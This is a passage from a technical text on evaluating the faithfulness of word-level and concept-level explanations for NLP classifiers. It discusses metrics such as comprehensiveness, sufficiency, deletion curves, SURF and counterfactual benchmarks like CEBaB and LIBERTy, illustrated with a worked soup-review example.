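A single bottleneck near the output can't show whether the evidence for a label appears early or late in the network. Gated Concept Adapters, which Ranjbar, Momtazi and Homayounpoor (2026), in *Gated Concept Adapters*, introduce, read attributes from several layers. At each chosen layer, a small network turns every token's vector into a short list of attribute values, and a gate between 0 and 1 can suppress any of them. The model then combines the tokens' values into one list $s^{(\ell)}$ for layer $\ell$. The score for label $k$ is

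$$z_k=b_k+\sum_{\ell}\alpha_{k\ell}\;w_k\cdot s^{(\ell)}$$

where $\alpha_{k\ell}$ is the share of attention that label $k$ gives to layer $\ell$. The contribution of a single attribute at a single layer is the product of its attention, weight and value. The layers still pass their full hidden vectors to one another, and only the final prediction is restricted to the attributes.

Training uses no attribute labels. Other terms in the loss encourage few active attributes and little overlap between them. After training, two language models propose names for the attributes based on typical phrases and examples, and a third chooses between the proposals. Ranjbar and colleagues treat the names as descriptions for inspection and don't claim that every attribute has a clear meaning.

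On GoEmotions, which has 28 overlapping emotion labels, the F1 score averaged over labels was 0.523 for ordinary RoBERTa and 0.459 for the adapters, with most of the loss on rare emotions. A version with one bottleneck at the last layer also scored 0.459, so using several layers didn't improve the score. The adapters' score rose to 0.509 when the researchers started from a RoBERTa already trained on the task, froze it, and trained only the adapters and the new final layer. On AG News, accuracy was 94.4 per cent for the adapters, 94.8 for RoBERTa and 94.5 for CB-LLM. CB-LLM had scored 90.0 on the same dataset in Bhan and colleagues' test, so models should be compared only within one study.

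Removing the ten attributes that most supported an emotion lowered its probability by 0.28 on average, while removing ten random ones lowered it by 0.001. The label therefore depends on those attributes, but this result does not show whether their names are accurate. The difference was larger, 0.37, for adapters trained without the extra terms.

Ranjbar and colleagues adjusted the attributes of a finished toxicity classifier automatically, and didn't test corrections by people. They learned a multiplier for each attribute and label, plus a small shift in each label's score, to make the classifier react less to mentions of identity groups. Replacing the group mentioned in a comment with another changed the toxicity score by an average of 0.45 before the adjustment and 0.24 after it. The classifier became better at ranking harmless comments that mention a group below toxic comments that don't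 (from 0.905 to 0.934, where 1 is perfect). It became worse at ranking toxic comments that mention a group above harmless comments that don't (from 0.970 to 0.951).

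## Testing whether word explanations are faithful

Researchers don't know the true reason BERT called a particular review negative, so they test word explanations indirectly. They measure how well the surrogate fits, remove the highest-ranked words and see how the output changes, or train a classifier to rely on a cue they chose. These tests can disagree about the same explanation, even for a text as short as the soup review.

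### Local fit

The cheapest test uses numbers that LIME already has. It compares the surrogate $g$ with the classifier $f$ on the perturbed copies, weighted as in the fit:

$$R^2 = 1-\frac{\sum_z \pi(z)\,\big(f(x_z)-g(z)\big)^2}{\sum_z \pi(z)\,\big(f(x_z)-\bar f\,\big)^2}$$

Here $\bar f$ is the weighted average of the classifier's outputs. For the soup review, $R^2$ is 0.89 for the equal-weight fit, which ranks "cold" first, and 0.91 for the fit with LIME's default kernel, which ranks it last. Both values are high, so a user cannot use $R^2$ to choose between the rankings.

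Even a perfect fit wouldn't show that the surrogate scores texts for the same reasons as the classifier. Two classifiers could give identical scores to all eight versions of the soup review even if one has learned to detect complaints about waiting and the other raises its score for any text containing both "nobody" and "hour". LIME would produce the same weights and the same $R^2$ for both, because it fits the surrogate only to those eight scores. The classifiers would give different scores to "Nobody minded that lunch lasted an hour", but deleting words from the soup review never produces that sentence.

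### Removing the words or keeping only them

Two other tests change the text according to the explanation. *ERASER* (DeYoung, Jain and colleagues, 2019) includes both in a benchmark of seven datasets, whose average text lengths range from 16 to almost 4,800 tokens. People marked rationales in all seven datasets, but agreement with those rationales measures plausibility, so the benchmark measures faithfulness separately.

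Let $S$ be the set of words that an explanation picks out, $x\setminus S$ the text without them, and $x_S$ the text with only them. For the label that the classifier gave the full text,

$$\text{comprehensiveness}(S)=f(x)-f(x\setminus S),\qquad \text{sufficiency}(S)=f(x)-f(x_S)$$

A good explanation has high comprehensiveness, because removing the important words should lower the score, and low sufficiency, because those words alone should nearly preserve it. The values below are for the soup review, with the other seven words always kept.

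| Words in the explanation | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| cold | 0.20 | 0.45 |
| nobody | 0.35 | 0.65 |
| hour | 0.35 | 0.65 |
| cold, nobody | 0.65 | 0.35 |
| nobody, hour | 0.45 | 0.20 |

Among single words, "cold" has the worst comprehensiveness and the best sufficiency. Deleting it leaves the whole complaint about the wait, which still scores 0.75. Keeping only "cold" gives a score of 0.50, whereas keeping only "nobody" or "hour" gives 0.30. With two words, the pair that includes "cold" instead has the better comprehensiveness and the worse sufficiency.

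The disagreement comes from the interaction between "nobody" and "hour". If every word added a fixed amount to the score, the two measures would always favour the same words for an explanation of a given length. Neither measure is wrong here, because they measure different properties of a classifier whose score depends on combinations of words. DeYoung and colleagues described how to measure faithfulness as an open question and didn't claim that their measures were the best.

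### Deletion and insertion curves

Using a single cut-off also makes the result depend on how many words the explanation includes. *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* (Hase, Xie and Bansal, 2021) averages over four lengths, keeping 5, 10, 20 and 50 per cent of the tokens to measure sufficiency and removing the same percentages to measure comprehensiveness.

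A deletion curve goes through every length. The tester removes the words one at a time, starting with the most important, and records the score after each removal. The area under the curve is the average of these scores, and a low value is good. An insertion curve starts without the words and adds them back in the same order, so a high value is good. For $n$ words in the order $w_1,\dots,w_n$,

$$\text{deletion}=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n} f\big(x\setminus\{w_1,\dots,w_i\}\big),\qquad \text{insertion}=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n} f\big(x_{\{w_1,\dots,w_i\}}\big)$$

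| Order | Deletion (lower is better) | Insertion (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| cold, nobody, hour | 0.42 | 0.68 |
| nobody, hour, cold | 0.43 | 0.67 |
| nobody, cold, hour | 0.37 | 0.62 |

The equal-weight fit and the Shapley values put "cold" first, and LIME's default kernel puts it last. The order with "cold" in the middle is the best on deletion and the worst on insertion. That order is also hard to defend as an explanation, because it puts "nobody" and "hour" at opposite ends of the list even though they play identical roles in this classifier.

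### When the explainer and the test both delete words

LIME and KernelSHAP estimate how deleting words changes the classifier's score, and the deletion curve measures the same kind of change. A good result shows that the explainer estimated these changes well, but not that the changes reveal what the classifier relies on in an intact review. If the classifier gives "The soup was cold and came for an" an odd score because the sentence is broken, that score affects both the explanation and the test, so the test can't detect the problem.

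A developer can also skip the surrogate and search directly for the words with the best test score. Hase and colleagues tried this on six text classification datasets, giving every method the same amount of compute. Of the methods they compared, which included LIME, Anchors and Integrated Gradients, only their own, Parallel Local Search, consistently beat random search. It beat the second-best method by up to 5.4 points on sufficiency and 17 on comprehensiveness.

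Such a search is a direct way to find which few words are enough to keep the label, if that is what a user wants to know. But its high score isn't independent evidence that the explanation is faithful, because the words were selected for that score.

### Unfamiliar texts in the test itself

Like the explainer, the test runs the classifier on unnatural text. Keeping 5 per cent of a 200-word review leaves ten words and 190 gaps. A common objection is that the score may fall because the text is strange rather than because information is missing.

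Hase and colleagues think this objection is too weak. For a finished classifier, replacing the words did cause the fall, and asking what would have happened if the classifier had trained on such texts means asking about a different classifier. Their own objection is that people expect an explanation to reflect what the classifier learned from its training data, but on texts unlike that data, the output depends heavily on other things, such as the network's random starting values.

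Their example is a BERT classifier trained on single words from a sentiment dictionary. Removing the only word leaves a lone mask token, which the training data never contained. To use invented figures, suppose two training runs differ only in random seed and both give "cold" a 0.90 probability of being negative. If one run gives the mask token 0.30 and the other gives it 0.80, the measured importance of "cold" is 0.60 in the first run and 0.10 in the second, although both learned the same thing about the word.

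One reply is to train the classifier on masked text. Hase and colleagues added a second copy of every training text, with the same label but only a random 5, 10, 20 or 50 per cent of its tokens. Accuracy fell by an average of 0.7 percentage points, but the classifiers became much more robust to missing words. Training on these copies helped far more than choosing the best of five ways to remove a token.

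But someone has to do this during training, so it doesn't help test explanations of a classifier already in use.

Madsen and colleagues at Guide Labs claim that the training of their language model, Steerling-8B, makes text with missing words a familiar kind of input. Training hides a random share of the tokens, from none to all of them, and the model learns to restore them. Such text might become unfamiliar again if the model were then trained as a classifier only on intact reviews.

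### Comparing scores from different classifiers

Raw scores are hard to compare across classifiers, because some are more confident than others or react more strongly to any missing word. One remedy is to divide the fall by the fall that results from removing all the words under test:

$$\text{normalised comprehensiveness}(S)=\frac{f(x)-f(x\setminus S)}{f(x)-f(x_\varnothing)}$$

where $x_\varnothing$ is the text without any of those words. For "cold" this is $0.20/0.75\approx0.27$. Suppose a second classifier gives the full review 0.65, the version without "cold" 0.55 and the version without all three words 0.50. Its raw fall is only 0.10, but the normalised value is 0.67, so "cold" accounts for a much larger share of what these words contribute.

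Normalising can't help decide between two explanations of the same text and classifier, because it divides both results by the same number. It also relies on the score for the most heavily damaged text, which may be the least meaningful score.

Results on legal documents show that comparing classifiers can leave much unclear. El Kacemi and colleagues trained their court-case classifier with and without a penalty that pushes apart the vectors of opposites such as "sincere" and "dishonest". The penalty was meant to reduce differences between demographic groups, but it hardly changed them or the classifier's accuracy. The researchers then explained 200 cases with KernelSHAP, repeated this for five random seeds, and used Integrated Gradients as a check. The table shows average sufficiency, where lower is better.

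| Tokens kept | KernelSHAP, no penalty | KernelSHAP, penalty | Integrated Gradients, no penalty | Integrated Gradients, penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.129 | 0.160 | 0.128 | 0.168 |
| 5% | 0.128 | 0.170 | 0.126 | 0.195 |
| 10% | 0.128 | 0.180 | 0.124 | 0.257 |

El Kacemi and colleagues conclude that the penalty made the explanations less faithful. KernelSHAP's sufficiency got worse with all five seeds, while comprehensiveness barely changed. A penalty on randomly paired words had the same effect.

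Another possible explanation is that the output for a document at least 90 per cent masked depends mostly on the masks, and that the penalty changed how the classifier responds to them. If the test measured how much evidence the kept tokens contain, keeping more of them should help. But keeping ten times as many makes almost no difference to KernelSHAP's score without the penalty, and with the penalty, keeping more of the supposedly important tokens takes the output further from the original. The researchers warn that the classifier's probabilities for such heavily masked documents may be unreliable. The two explainers' agreement doesn't remove this doubt, because both were scored with the same masking test.

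KernelSHAP also had only 128 perturbed copies for documents of up to 512 tokens, so its rankings may be noisy.

### LIME, SHAP and gradient methods compared

Gradient methods use the slope of the classifier's output with respect to each token's vector. The simplest takes the slope at the text itself, while Integrated Gradients adds up slopes along a path from a blank input to the text. In 2021, Zafar and colleagues compared both with KernelSHAP by replacing tokens in each method's order of importance until the predicted label changed. These are the average percentages of tokens they had to replace for BERT classifiers; lower is better.

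| Method | Financial news | SST-2 | IMDb | Biographies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random order | 72 | 61 | 58 | 51 |
| Simple gradient | 68 | 50 | 46 | 28 |
| Integrated Gradients | 68 | 38 | 39 | 24 |
| KernelSHAP | 60 | 22 | 10 | 15 |

KernelSHAP had the best score in all 16 combinations of four networks and four datasets. The test favours KernelSHAP because the method learns from texts with missing words. The test is also coarse. In the soup review, with a cut-off of one half, the label changes after two of the three deletions, whatever order the words are deleted in.

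Zafar and colleagues then replaced the classifiers' final layers with untrained, random ones. The explanations still beat a random order, which the researchers count as a failure. That seems too harsh, because even an untrained classifier responds to some words more than others, and an accurate explanation should rank those words highly. The overlap between explanations is more informative. With KernelSHAP, the top quarters of tokens overlapped by an average of 65 per cent between two trained classifiers, but by 29 per cent between a trained and an untrained one. With the simple gradient, the figures were 68 and 69 per cent, so its top tokens reveal little about what the final layers learned.

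*DeepFaith* (Guo, Ding and colleagues, 2025) includes LIME and reports partly opposite results. The researchers explained two kinds of classifier, Transformers (the family that includes BERT) and LSTMs, an older type of network that reads a text one token at a time. The table gives deletion and insertion scores for five of the nine methods. Occlusion removes one token at a time and records the change. DeepFaith is the researchers' own method.

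| Method | IMDb, LSTM: deletion | IMDb, LSTM: insertion | AG News, Transformer: deletion | AG News, Transformer: insertion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.551 | 0.890 | 0.285 | 0.816 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.508 | 0.913 | 0.328 | 0.897 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.167 | 0.832 | 0.545 | 0.808 |
| Occlusion | 0.169 | 0.832 | 0.163 | 0.811 |
| DeepFaith | 0.151 | 0.872 | 0.277 | 0.901 |

On the film reviews, LIME was the worst of the nine methods on deletion and the second-best on insertion. KernelSHAP was second-worst on deletion and best on insertion. On the news articles, LIME came third on both measures, while Integrated Gradients dropped from second place on deletion to near the bottom.

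These figures are weak evidence of how LIME and KernelSHAP perform in normal use, because each had only ten perturbed copies per text. LIME's default is 5,000, and some inputs here had up to 500 tokens. Ten copies can't determine hundreds of weights, which probably explains why KernelSHAP did so much worse on deletion here than in the 2021 test. LIME's scores on the two curves for the film reviews, 0.551 and 0.890, are also further apart than expected. With so few copies, its word order should be close to random, and on a long text a random order should score about the same on both curves if both fill the gaps in the same way. Something other than LIME's weights, such as how the software orders tied words, may have influenced the result.

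DeepFaith is a network that learns to produce word scores $s_i$. Its training rewards a high correlation, over many sets of words $I$, between

$$\sum_{i\in I}s_i \qquad\text{and}\qquad f(x)-f(x\setminus I)$$

DeepFaith also learns from other methods' explanations, after a filter removes those that score badly on any of ten faithfulness measures. Guo and colleagues then use the same ten measures to evaluate DeepFaith. It had the best average rank on both film-review classifiers and tied for the best on both news classifiers, but this is weak evidence that its explanations are faithful because it was trained on these measures.

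Some of the ten measures also overlap. For any order of deletion, the average fall in score and the average remaining score add up to roughly the original score, so including both counts one result twice. For the LSTM on AG News, the two figures add up to about 0.94 or 0.95 for seven methods but only 0.85 for DeepFaith and occlusion. The deletion scores for those two methods are probably misprints, each 0.1 too low, and another table in the paper gives DeepFaith 0.297 instead of 0.197. With both scores corrected, DeepFaith's average rank would be 3.0, behind Gradient SHAP, which estimates Shapley values from slopes and ranks 2.8 on average.

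Guo and colleagues also offer a proof that one set of word scores can be optimal on all ten measures at once. The proof assumes that there are scores for which removing a set of words with a larger total always lowers the output at least as much as removing a set with a smaller total. No such scores exist for the soup review. Removing "hour" lowers the output more than removing "cold", so "hour" would need the higher score. But removing "cold" and "nobody" lowers it by 0.65, while removing "hour" and "nobody" lowers it by only 0.45, so "cold" would need the higher score.

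### Planting a cue

A test that didn't depend on deletion would need to know the classifier's reasons in advance. Taking those reasons from a simpler, readable classifier doesn't work well. In *Support-Contra Asymmetry in LLM Explanations*, Patil (2025) removed the words in AG News articles that most supported a linear classifier's labels, then had the language model DeepSeek-R1 classify the articles. DeepSeek-R1's accuracy was 84.8 per cent, compared with 85.4 per cent after random words were removed. News articles often repeat their evidence, so accuracy may hide some effects, but words that matter to one model needn't matter much to another. Patil therefore treats overlap with the linear model's words as agreement with outside evidence, not as faithfulness.

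Researchers can instead build the reason into the training data. For example, a developer could insert the meaningless token "zq" into some of the training reviews and label all of those negative, whatever they say. The developer then adds "zq" to new, favourable reviews. If the classifier calls them negative, it has learned the cue, and a faithful explanation should rank "zq" at the top. With $C_i$ for the $m$ planted tokens in text $i$, and $T_i$ for the explanation's top $m$ tokens, the recovery rate over $N$ texts is

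$$\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{|T_i\cap C_i|}{m}$$

If the developer adds "zq" to a favourable review of the soup and the classifier then labels the review negative, an explanation that highlights "soup" instead of "zq" has failed. The developer can establish this without deleting any words.

Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021), in *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, used partly synthetic data of this kind to test four standard classes of method on BERT and LSTM classifiers. Some of the most popular configurations did poorly even on simple cues. A method that others had judged too simplistic worked very well for BERT.

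If a method fails such an easy task, there is strong reason not to trust it with that classifier. Passing is weaker evidence in its favor, because "zq" affects the prediction by itself, whereas real reasons often depend on several words together. For example, a developer could plant two tokens that affect the prediction only when both are present. LIME would probably list both and get a perfect recovery score without showing that the classifier needs the pair.

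## Testing whether attribute explanations are faithful

An explanation that gives slow service a weight of 2.48 is faithful only if the score called "slow service" measures slow service, slow service affects the classifier's output, and the weight matches the size of that effect.

An explanation can pass one of these tests and fail another. In earlier examples, a probe measured price complaints that the classifier did not use, a score named "slow service" responded to the word "hour", and a weight was too large because the surrogate left out a related attribute.

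| What must be true | How to test it |
|---|---|
| The score measures the attribute it is named after | Compare scores with people's labels on new texts, including texts edited to change only that attribute |
| The attribute affects the output | Remove the attribute from the hidden representation or the text, and run the classifier again |
| The weight matches the effect | Compare the change that the explanation predicts with the change that occurs |

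Testing whether a probe detects the attribute it is named for requires edited texts. In ordinary reviews, slow service and the word "hour" usually appear together, so a probe that responds only to the word would do well. *ConceptSMILE* (Mollapour, Dehghani and colleagues, 2026) runs a related check on images of the retina by changing parts of an image and recording how the attribute scores change.

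### Changing the hidden representation

A developer with access to the classifier's internals can change $h$ along an attribute's direction and run the remaining layers on the result. Li, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Readability and Faithfulness of Concept-based Explanations*, define two such changes for any attribute score $a(h)$. Shifting makes the tiny change of length $\epsilon$ that raises the score most, and ablation makes the smallest change that brings the score to zero:

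$$h_{\text{shift}}=\arg\max_{\lVert h'-h\rVert=\epsilon} a(h'), \qquad h_{\text{abl}}=\arg\min_{a(h')=0}\lVert h'-h\rVert^2$$

If $a(h)=v\cdot h$, shifting moves $h$ along $v$, as TCAV does, and ablation is the same as erasure. Erasure doesn't change the constant $c$ that a logistic probe adds to $v\cdot h$, so the probe's score after ablation is $\sigma(c)$, which may not be low. With $c=1$, the probe would still give the review a score of 0.73 for slow service, so a developer should check the score after ablation before drawing conclusions from the output.

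Li and colleagues measure the change in output as the change in training loss, the divergence between the two sets of probabilities, or the change in the score of either the predicted or the correct label. Combining these with shifting and ablation gives seven usable measures of faithfulness.

Nobody knows the true faithfulness of a direction, so Li and colleagues judged the measures by standards from psychological testing. A measure is reliable if it gives similar results when repeated or used on different data, and valid if it agrees with other measures of the same property but not with measures of something else. They took 100 single units and 100 sparse autoencoder features from the middle layer of Pythia-70M, a small language model, and scored them on about 328,000 tokens of text. They also scored readability, mostly by the similarity in meaning of the tokens that activate a direction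 most, and had three people rate it from 1 to 5. The model predicts the next token, so these results don't come from a text classifier in the usual sense.

Four measures had reliability coefficients below the usual standard of 0.9. One measured faithfulness as the change in loss after a tiny shift, and two measured readability by counting how often words occur together. The fourth was a language model's score for feature descriptions, produced by a 2023 procedure. Dugan and colleagues later used a score of this kind to choose features for their AI-text detector, and repeating the scoring would show whether their selection is also unreliable.

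The remaining faithfulness measures had an average correlation of about 0.5 with one another and between 0.0 and 0.3 with the readability measures. Features that are easy to understand are therefore not much more likely than others to affect the output.

This is weak validation of the faithfulness measures. They all run the model on altered hidden vectors, so they could agree because they share an error. A calculation with no randomness also passes the repetition test even if it measures the wrong thing. The readability measures, by contrast, could be checked against human ratings. The best automatic measure of what activates a feature had a rank correlation of 0.70 with those ratings, slightly above the 0.67 for the language model's score, which cost about a dollar per feature.

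### Checking a measure with random explanations

Kumar and Ahuja (2025), in *Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations*, reject tests that delete attributes, since deletion can affect other attributes and produce unrealistic vectors. Their alternative, SURF (surrogate faithfulness), leaves the input alone. It multiplies each attribute score by the weight in the explanation, adds up the products, and compares the sum with the classifier's real score for every label $i$:

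$$\hat z_i=\sum_k \alpha_{ik}\,a_{ik}(h)$$

SURF reports two errors between the surrogate and the classifier: the average absolute difference in label scores, and half the sum of the absolute differences in label probabilities. For the soup review, the attribute surrogate gives "negative" a probability of 0.92 and the classifier gives it 0.95, so the probability error is 0.03. But the two label scores differ by 2.48 in the surrogate and 2.94 in the classifier, a discrepancy of 0.46. Softmax compresses score differences when a probability is close to 0 or 1, which is a reason to report both errors.

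Kumar and Ahuja then tested the measures themselves. They started with a perfect explanation, made from the weights of the classifier's last layer, and replaced parts of it with random numbers. With a good measure, the error should rise as the explanation gets more random. They compared SURF with two older approaches. One, from a method called ICE, rebuilds the hidden vector from the attribute scores and feeds it to the classifier's last layer. The other uses the trained network $q$ from Yeh and colleagues' completeness score. These are the probability errors for a classifier of photographs.

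| Explanation | Rebuilt vector (ICE) | Trained network (completeness) | SURF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier's own last layer | 0.000 | 0.865 | 0.000 |
| Same directions, random weights | 0.000 | 0.865 | 0.862 |
| Random directions and weights | 0.882 | 0.125 | 0.883 |

The two older approaches don't use the explanation's weights, so they can't detect wrong weights. The trained network gave the completely random explanation the lowest error, which fits Schmalwasser and colleagues' finding about random directions. With a different training loss, the network's error was 0.883 in all three rows. SURF behaves as it should, although its zero in the first row was guaranteed because the perfect explanation has exactly the form that SURF calculates.

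Kumar and Ahuja used SURF to compare seven methods that find directions without labelled examples, with five directions for each output. On the photographs, sparse autoencoders did best, with a probability error of 0.195. ICE's explanations led to the same label as the classifier for 98.9 per cent of the photographs, but their probability error was 0.628, so an explanation can match the classifier's labels even when its weights are badly wrong. ConceptSHAP's error was 0.882, but the comparison may be partly unfair to it, since its weights are shares of completeness and were not meant to multiply attribute scores.

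All of these experiments used image models and only their last layer. The same sum would work for a text classifier with a linear last layer, but the seven methods might rank differently. SURF also doesn't test the names given to attributes, and the perfect explanation in the table consists of unnamed directions.

### Changing one attribute of the text

Editing a text tests how well an explanation predicts changes in the classifier's output. Suppose someone changes the soup review to "The soup was cold and a waiter came at once", and the invented classifier's probability of "negative" falls from 0.95 to 0.50. The attribute surrogate's score for slow service goes from 1 to 0, so its output falls from 0.92 to 0.50. The real change is −0.45 and the predicted change is −0.42, so the error is 0.03.

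Abraham, D'Oosterlinck and colleagues (2022), in *CEBaB*, turned this comparison into a benchmark. Let $x$ be a review in which an attribute has the value $c$, and let $x'$ be the review that the same person would have written about the same visit if the value had been $c'$. The individual causal effect of the attribute, and the error of an explanation method $E$ over a set $D$ of such pairs, are

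$$\text{effect}(x,x')=f(x')-f(x), \qquad \text{error}(E)=\frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{(x,x')\in D}\text{Dist}\big(f(x')-f(x),\,E(x,c')\big)$$

$f$ returns the probabilities of all labels, so each effect is a vector. Abraham and colleagues use three distances to compare the real and predicted effects. Euclidean distance depends on both the direction and the size of the effects, cosine distance depends only on direction, and the difference in length depends only on size. For the soup review, the real effect is (−0.45, 0.45) and the predicted one is (−0.42, 0.42). The Euclidean distance and the difference in length are both 0.04, and the cosine distance is 0. With two labels, the cosine distance between non-zero effects can only be 0 or 2, so it is more informative for classifiers with more labels.

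The same edit could test a word explanation, but this would require a rule for turning word weights into a predicted effect. One simple rule is to treat the edit as removing "nobody" and "hour" and ignore the new words. The linear fit with equal weights then predicts a fall of 0.50, the Shapley values 0.48, and LIME with its default kernel about 0.63. On this edit, Shapley values would predict the effect about as well as the attribute surrogate. The rule would fail if the classifier responded strongly to "at once", which has no weight in an explanation of the original review.

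Neither CEBaB nor its successor LIBERTy includes a word-level method, so their results can't settle which kind of explanation predicts such changes better.

### CEBaB: restaurant reviews edited by people

CEBaB started from 2,299 reviews on the booking site OpenTable. Crowdworkers edited them to describe the food, service, ambiance or noise as good or bad, or to remove any mention of it, and tried to leave the rest unchanged. This produced 15,089 texts in total. Five workers labelled each text for all four attributes, and five rated it from one to five stars. In 99 per cent of the edits, the majority label matched the change the editor was asked to make.

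The star ratings show how much each attribute affects people's judgments. Running a classifier on the same pairs measures the attribute's effect on its predictions. The table gives the average change in stars when a complaint about an attribute is changed to praise.

| Attribute | People's ratings | BERT |
|---|---|---|
| Food | 1.84 | 1.90 |
| Service | 0.98 | 1.42 |
| Ambiance | 0.93 | 1.27 |
| Noise | 0.72 | 0.75 |

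Service affects BERT's predictions almost 50% more than it affects people's judgments. A faithful explanation of BERT has to give the larger effect, even though the smaller one describes restaurants more accurately.

The pairs also show a weakness of attributes with only two values. Removing a complaint about service from a review raises BERT's rating by 0.89 stars on average, while replacing it with praise raises the rating by 1.42. The "slow service" score is 0 in both cases, so the attribute surrogate for the soup review would predict the same change for each.

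Abraham and colleagues compared six explanation methods with a simple baseline. To estimate the effect of an edit, the baseline finds another real review with the attribute labels that the edited review should have, then subtracts the classifier's output for the original review from its output for this one. The baseline did best overall at explaining BERT. Iterative nullspace projection and S-Learner each equalled it on at least one of the three distances, while the other methods, including TCAV and ConceptSHAP, did worse on all three. Iterative nullspace projection repeatedly erases an attribute's direction from the hidden vectors. S-Learner fits a logistic regression that predicts the classifier's output from attribute labels, so it is essentially the attribute surrogate described earlier.

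The methods didn't all receive the same information. The baseline and S-Learner received the attribute's new value and a prediction of the other labels. TCAV and ConceptSHAP received neither, so their output was the same whether the service became good or went unmentioned. TCAV also measures the slope of a label's score rather than predicting how far the probabilities will move. Still, a developer in 2022 could have better predicted how improved service would change BERT's output by looking up a similar review than by using most of the published methods.

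### Explanations made from edited or matched texts

The baseline's success suggests using a comparison text as the explanation. This avoids a common error in methods that only compare averages. Suppose a classifier gives 0.9 to reviews that complain about food and 0.1 to all others, and ignores service. If 80 per cent of reviews with slow service also complain about food, compared with 20 per cent of the rest, the average output is 0.74 with slow service and 0.26 without it. The difference of 0.48 comes entirely from the food complaints. They are a confounder, an attribute that distorts the comparison because it occurs together with the one under study. Comparing two reviews that differ in service but not in whether they complain about food would correctly show no effect.

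In *CausaLM*, Feder, Oved and colleagues (2020) had tried to estimate an attribute's effect without writing new texts. They trained a copy of the language model further, with an added task that makes it lose information about the attribute. CEBaB's version includes a second task that preserves information about the most closely correlated confounder. The estimated effect is the difference between a new classifier's output on the altered representation and the original classifier's output. The method can estimate the effect of removing an attribute, but not of changing it from bad to good. The two networks may also differ for reasons unrelated to the attribute.

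*Causal Proxy Models for Concept-Based Model Explanations* (2022) trains a second model to imitate the classifier on both original and edited texts, so each classifier needs its own explainer model.

*Faithful Explanations of Black-box NLP Models Using LLM-generated Counterfactuals* (Gat, Calderon and colleagues, 2023) uses a language model to write the edits. The prompt names the attribute to change and the confounders to keep fixed, and the explanation is the difference between the classifier's outputs before and after the edit. The method needs no access to the classifier's internals, and the same edits work for any classifier.

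Writing new texts is slow, so Gat and colleagues also developed a matching method that is up to 1,000 times faster. It searches a collection of real reviews for the best substitute for a newly written one, using an encoder trained on ChatGPT's edits to measure similarity. If the goal is to change the service in "Excellent lobster and decor, but rude waiter", the ideal match has the same lobster and decor with a friendly waiter. A different review that praises the food, ambiance and service ranks next. A review that still has the rude waiter but no longer mentions the decor should rank lower, because it changes the decor instead of the service.

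The table shows average errors on CEBaB for five classifiers: three BERT-type networks and two versions of Llama 2. The last column shows the errors when the method averages the effects from ten comparison texts.

| Source of the comparison text | One text | Ten texts |
|---|---|---|
| T5, a small language model trained on human edits | 0.28 | 0.24 |
| ChatGPT, with three examples in the prompt | 0.30 | 0.28 |
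| ChatGPT, without examples | 0.32 | 0.29 |
| Matching, Gat and colleagues' encoder | 0.52 | 0.46 |
| Matching, same attribute labels (CEBaB's baseline) | 0.58 | 0.49 |
| Matching, encoder trained to predict stars | 0.66 | 0.53 |
| Random review with the attribute's new value | 0.66 | 0.54 |

Written edits had clearly lower error than matched reviews. Adding the human-edited reviews to the collection reduced the new encoder's error to 0.09, so most of its error came from a lack of good matches. Averaging reduced the error of every method. Even the average of ten random reviews had a lower error than one review with the right labels, probably because a single review has many quirks that also affect the classifier.

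An explanation method is order-faithful if, on average, it ranks one change above another exactly when the first has the larger causal effect. Gat and colleagues proved that explanations from approximate counterfactuals (texts that stand in for $x'$) have this property whenever the classifier's expected output on those texts equals its output under the real change. Nothing guarantees that equality for ChatGPT's edits. They also proved that a method that uses only observed data can't always be order-faithful, because an unseen confounder could reverse two effects without altering the observed texts. The method would then give the same ranking in both situations and be wrong in one of them.

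### LIBERTy: texts from an explicit causal model

CEBaB's reference answers depend on how crowdworkers edit short reviews. *LIBERTy* (Toker, Calderon and colleagues, January 2026) replaces the crowdworkers with a process whose every step is known. A set of equations computes the attributes from one another and from random noise. GPT-4o then writes a text that expresses those attributes, using a persona, such as a few facts about a nurse's life, and a template that sets the structure.

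To create the comparison text, the researchers change one attribute and recalculate every attribute that depends on it, keeping the noise, persona and template the same. GPT-4o then writes the text again. They turn off random sampling, so the same instructions should always produce the same text.

One of the three datasets consists of interviews with nurses, and the classifier predicts whether a nurse has experienced violence at work. In that dataset, gender $G$ (1 for male) and race $R$ (a code from 0 to 3) influence the department:

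$$D=\text{round}(0.5\,G+0.4\,R+0.4+\varepsilon_D)$$

The full equation also keeps $D$ between 0 and 3. For a man with $R=0$ and a noise term of 0.8, the sum is 1.7, which rounds to 2, the psychiatric department. If he had been a woman, the sum would be 1.2, which rounds to 1, intensive care. The comparison text therefore changes both the gender and the department.

In the other datasets, the classifier predicts a disease from posts about symptoms and grades personal statements by job applicants. The texts average more than 300 words, and each dataset has 932 to 1,317 pairs. The researchers explained five models, all from 2024 or earlier. They trained DeBERTa, T5 and a small Qwen model on the tasks, and prompted Llama 3.1 and GPT-4o for labels.

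LIBERTy measures an explanation's error as the average of CEBaB's three distances. Its second measure applies order-faithfulness to single texts. For two changes to a text, it is the share of labels for which the explanation orders the two effects correctly. In the soup review, fixing the service changes the probability of "negative" by −0.45 and fixing the food changes it by −0.20. The surrogate predicts −0.42 and −0.17, so it orders the effects correctly for that label. Halving both predictions would not change this measure, so it suits explanations whose weights have an arbitrary scale.

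| Method | Error (lower is better) | Order-faithfulness (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Matching, DeBERTa trained to predict the label | 0.34 | 0.74 |
| Matching, predicted attribute probabilities | 0.44 | 0.69 |
| Matching, predicted attribute values | 0.45 | 0.69 |
| Matching, general sentence encoder | 0.49 | 0.65 |
| Matching, DeBERTa without task training | 0.51 | 0.64 |
| Edits by Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.55 | 0.49 |
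| Erasure (LEACE), disease posts only | 0.65 | 0.46 |

The language model's edits, the best method on CEBaB, rank near the bottom here. On average, they ordered effects no better than random guessing, which would give an order-faithfulness of about 0.5.

Matching with an encoder trained on the label also ranked differently on the two benchmarks. It was no better than a random review on CEBaB when each method used one text, but it is the best method on LIBERTy. Part of its lead comes from the encoder's similarity to one of the explained classifiers, which was also a DeBERTa trained on the same task. The method's error was 0.16 for that classifier and 0.48 for GPT-4o, though 0.48 was still the lowest error of any method for GPT-4o.

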